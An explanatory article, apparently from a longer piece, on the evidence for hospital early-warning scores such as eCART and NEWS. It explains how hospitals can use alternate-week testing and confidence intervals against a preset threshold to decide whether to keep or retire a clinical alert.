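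Edelson and colleagues point out that deaths fell at Kaiser Permanente without a demonstrated improvement in the process of care. A study of an earlier version of eCART did find such changes. Staff moved more patients to intensive care, moved them earlier and checked vital signs more often, and mortality among high-risk patients was lower. The lack of similar evidence at Kaiser Permanente is a reason for some doubt, but nurses and doctors do many useful things that a database doesn't record. The Kaiser Permanente study supports the whole programme, including its dedicated nurses, and not the model alone.

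#### The evidence for simple scores

A new system usually has to outperform the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), and the evidence that NEWS helps patients is weak. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies. Seventeen were before-and-after studies without a control group, and only one was a randomized trial. Pooling eleven of the 20 gave 21% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%), but the reviewers rate this evidence as low-certainty.

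*Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* studied a stepped rollout and found no measurable difference when such a score moved from paper to a computer. The hazard ratio for death was 0.96, but its confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.36, so the study can't rule out about a third fewer deaths or a third more.

A trial that compares a new model with no score could make the model look valuable even if NEWS would have done as much. And because nobody has firmly established how much NEWS helps patients, evidence that a model ranks patients better than NEWS doesn't show that the model saves lives.

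### When to keep a tool and when to retire it

Most hospitals are too small to measure an effect on deaths. They can measure whether the tool changes care for the patients it is meant to help, and rely on larger trials to show whether that change saves lives. For a sepsis alert, a suitable measure is the time from arrival to antibiotics among patients who were still untreated when their score crossed the threshold. The hospital can compute the score for every patient but show alerts only in alternate weeks, which gives it a comparison group from the same season. The comparison should include every patient above the threshold, even those whose alerts nobody answered.

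If the clinicians agree beforehand that the alert has to save at least 30 minutes to be worth the interruptions, they can decide what to do by comparing the confidence interval with that threshold.

| Time saved (95% confidence interval) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 35 to 70 minutes | Keep the alert |
| −10 to 60 minutes | Continue the test, because it was too small |
| −5 to 12 minutes | Retire the alert, or change the response and test again |

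The alert in the last row should be retired even though it hasn't been shown to harm anyone, because even the most favourable value in the interval is less than half of what the clinicians asked for. Before retiring it, the hospital should check whether staff responded to the alerts. If staff ignored most of them, the hospital's response failed, and a second test with a dedicated nurse might be worthwhile. If staff responded promptly and nothing changed, they probably already knew about the patients.

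Faster treatment for some patients may harm others, so the hospital should also track antibiotics given to people who turn out to have no infection, *C. difficile* infections, and waiting times and deaths among patients without an alert. A clear rise in any of these is a reason to stop unless the benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

Saving time can be a sufficient reason to keep an emergency triage tool, provided that triage remains safe. The hospital might require that the share of critically ill patients ranked too low rises by no more than one percentage point, and that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If 10% of such patients are ranked too low now, showing this takes about 7,000 critically ill patients before the tool is introduced and another 7,000 after, assuming the true rate doesn't change. A department that sees 1,000 a year can't do this alone and would have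 to pool its data with others or accept a looser limit. A result of "no significant difference" from a few hundred patients doesn't meet the requirement.

A tool can also be worth keeping if it achieves the same outcomes with less work. If a new score leads to the same outcomes as NEWS with a third fewer visits by the rapid-response team, the hospital should keep it, because the team can spend the time saved on other patients. If it does no better than NEWS on outcomes or workload, the hospital should stop using it and save the licence fee.
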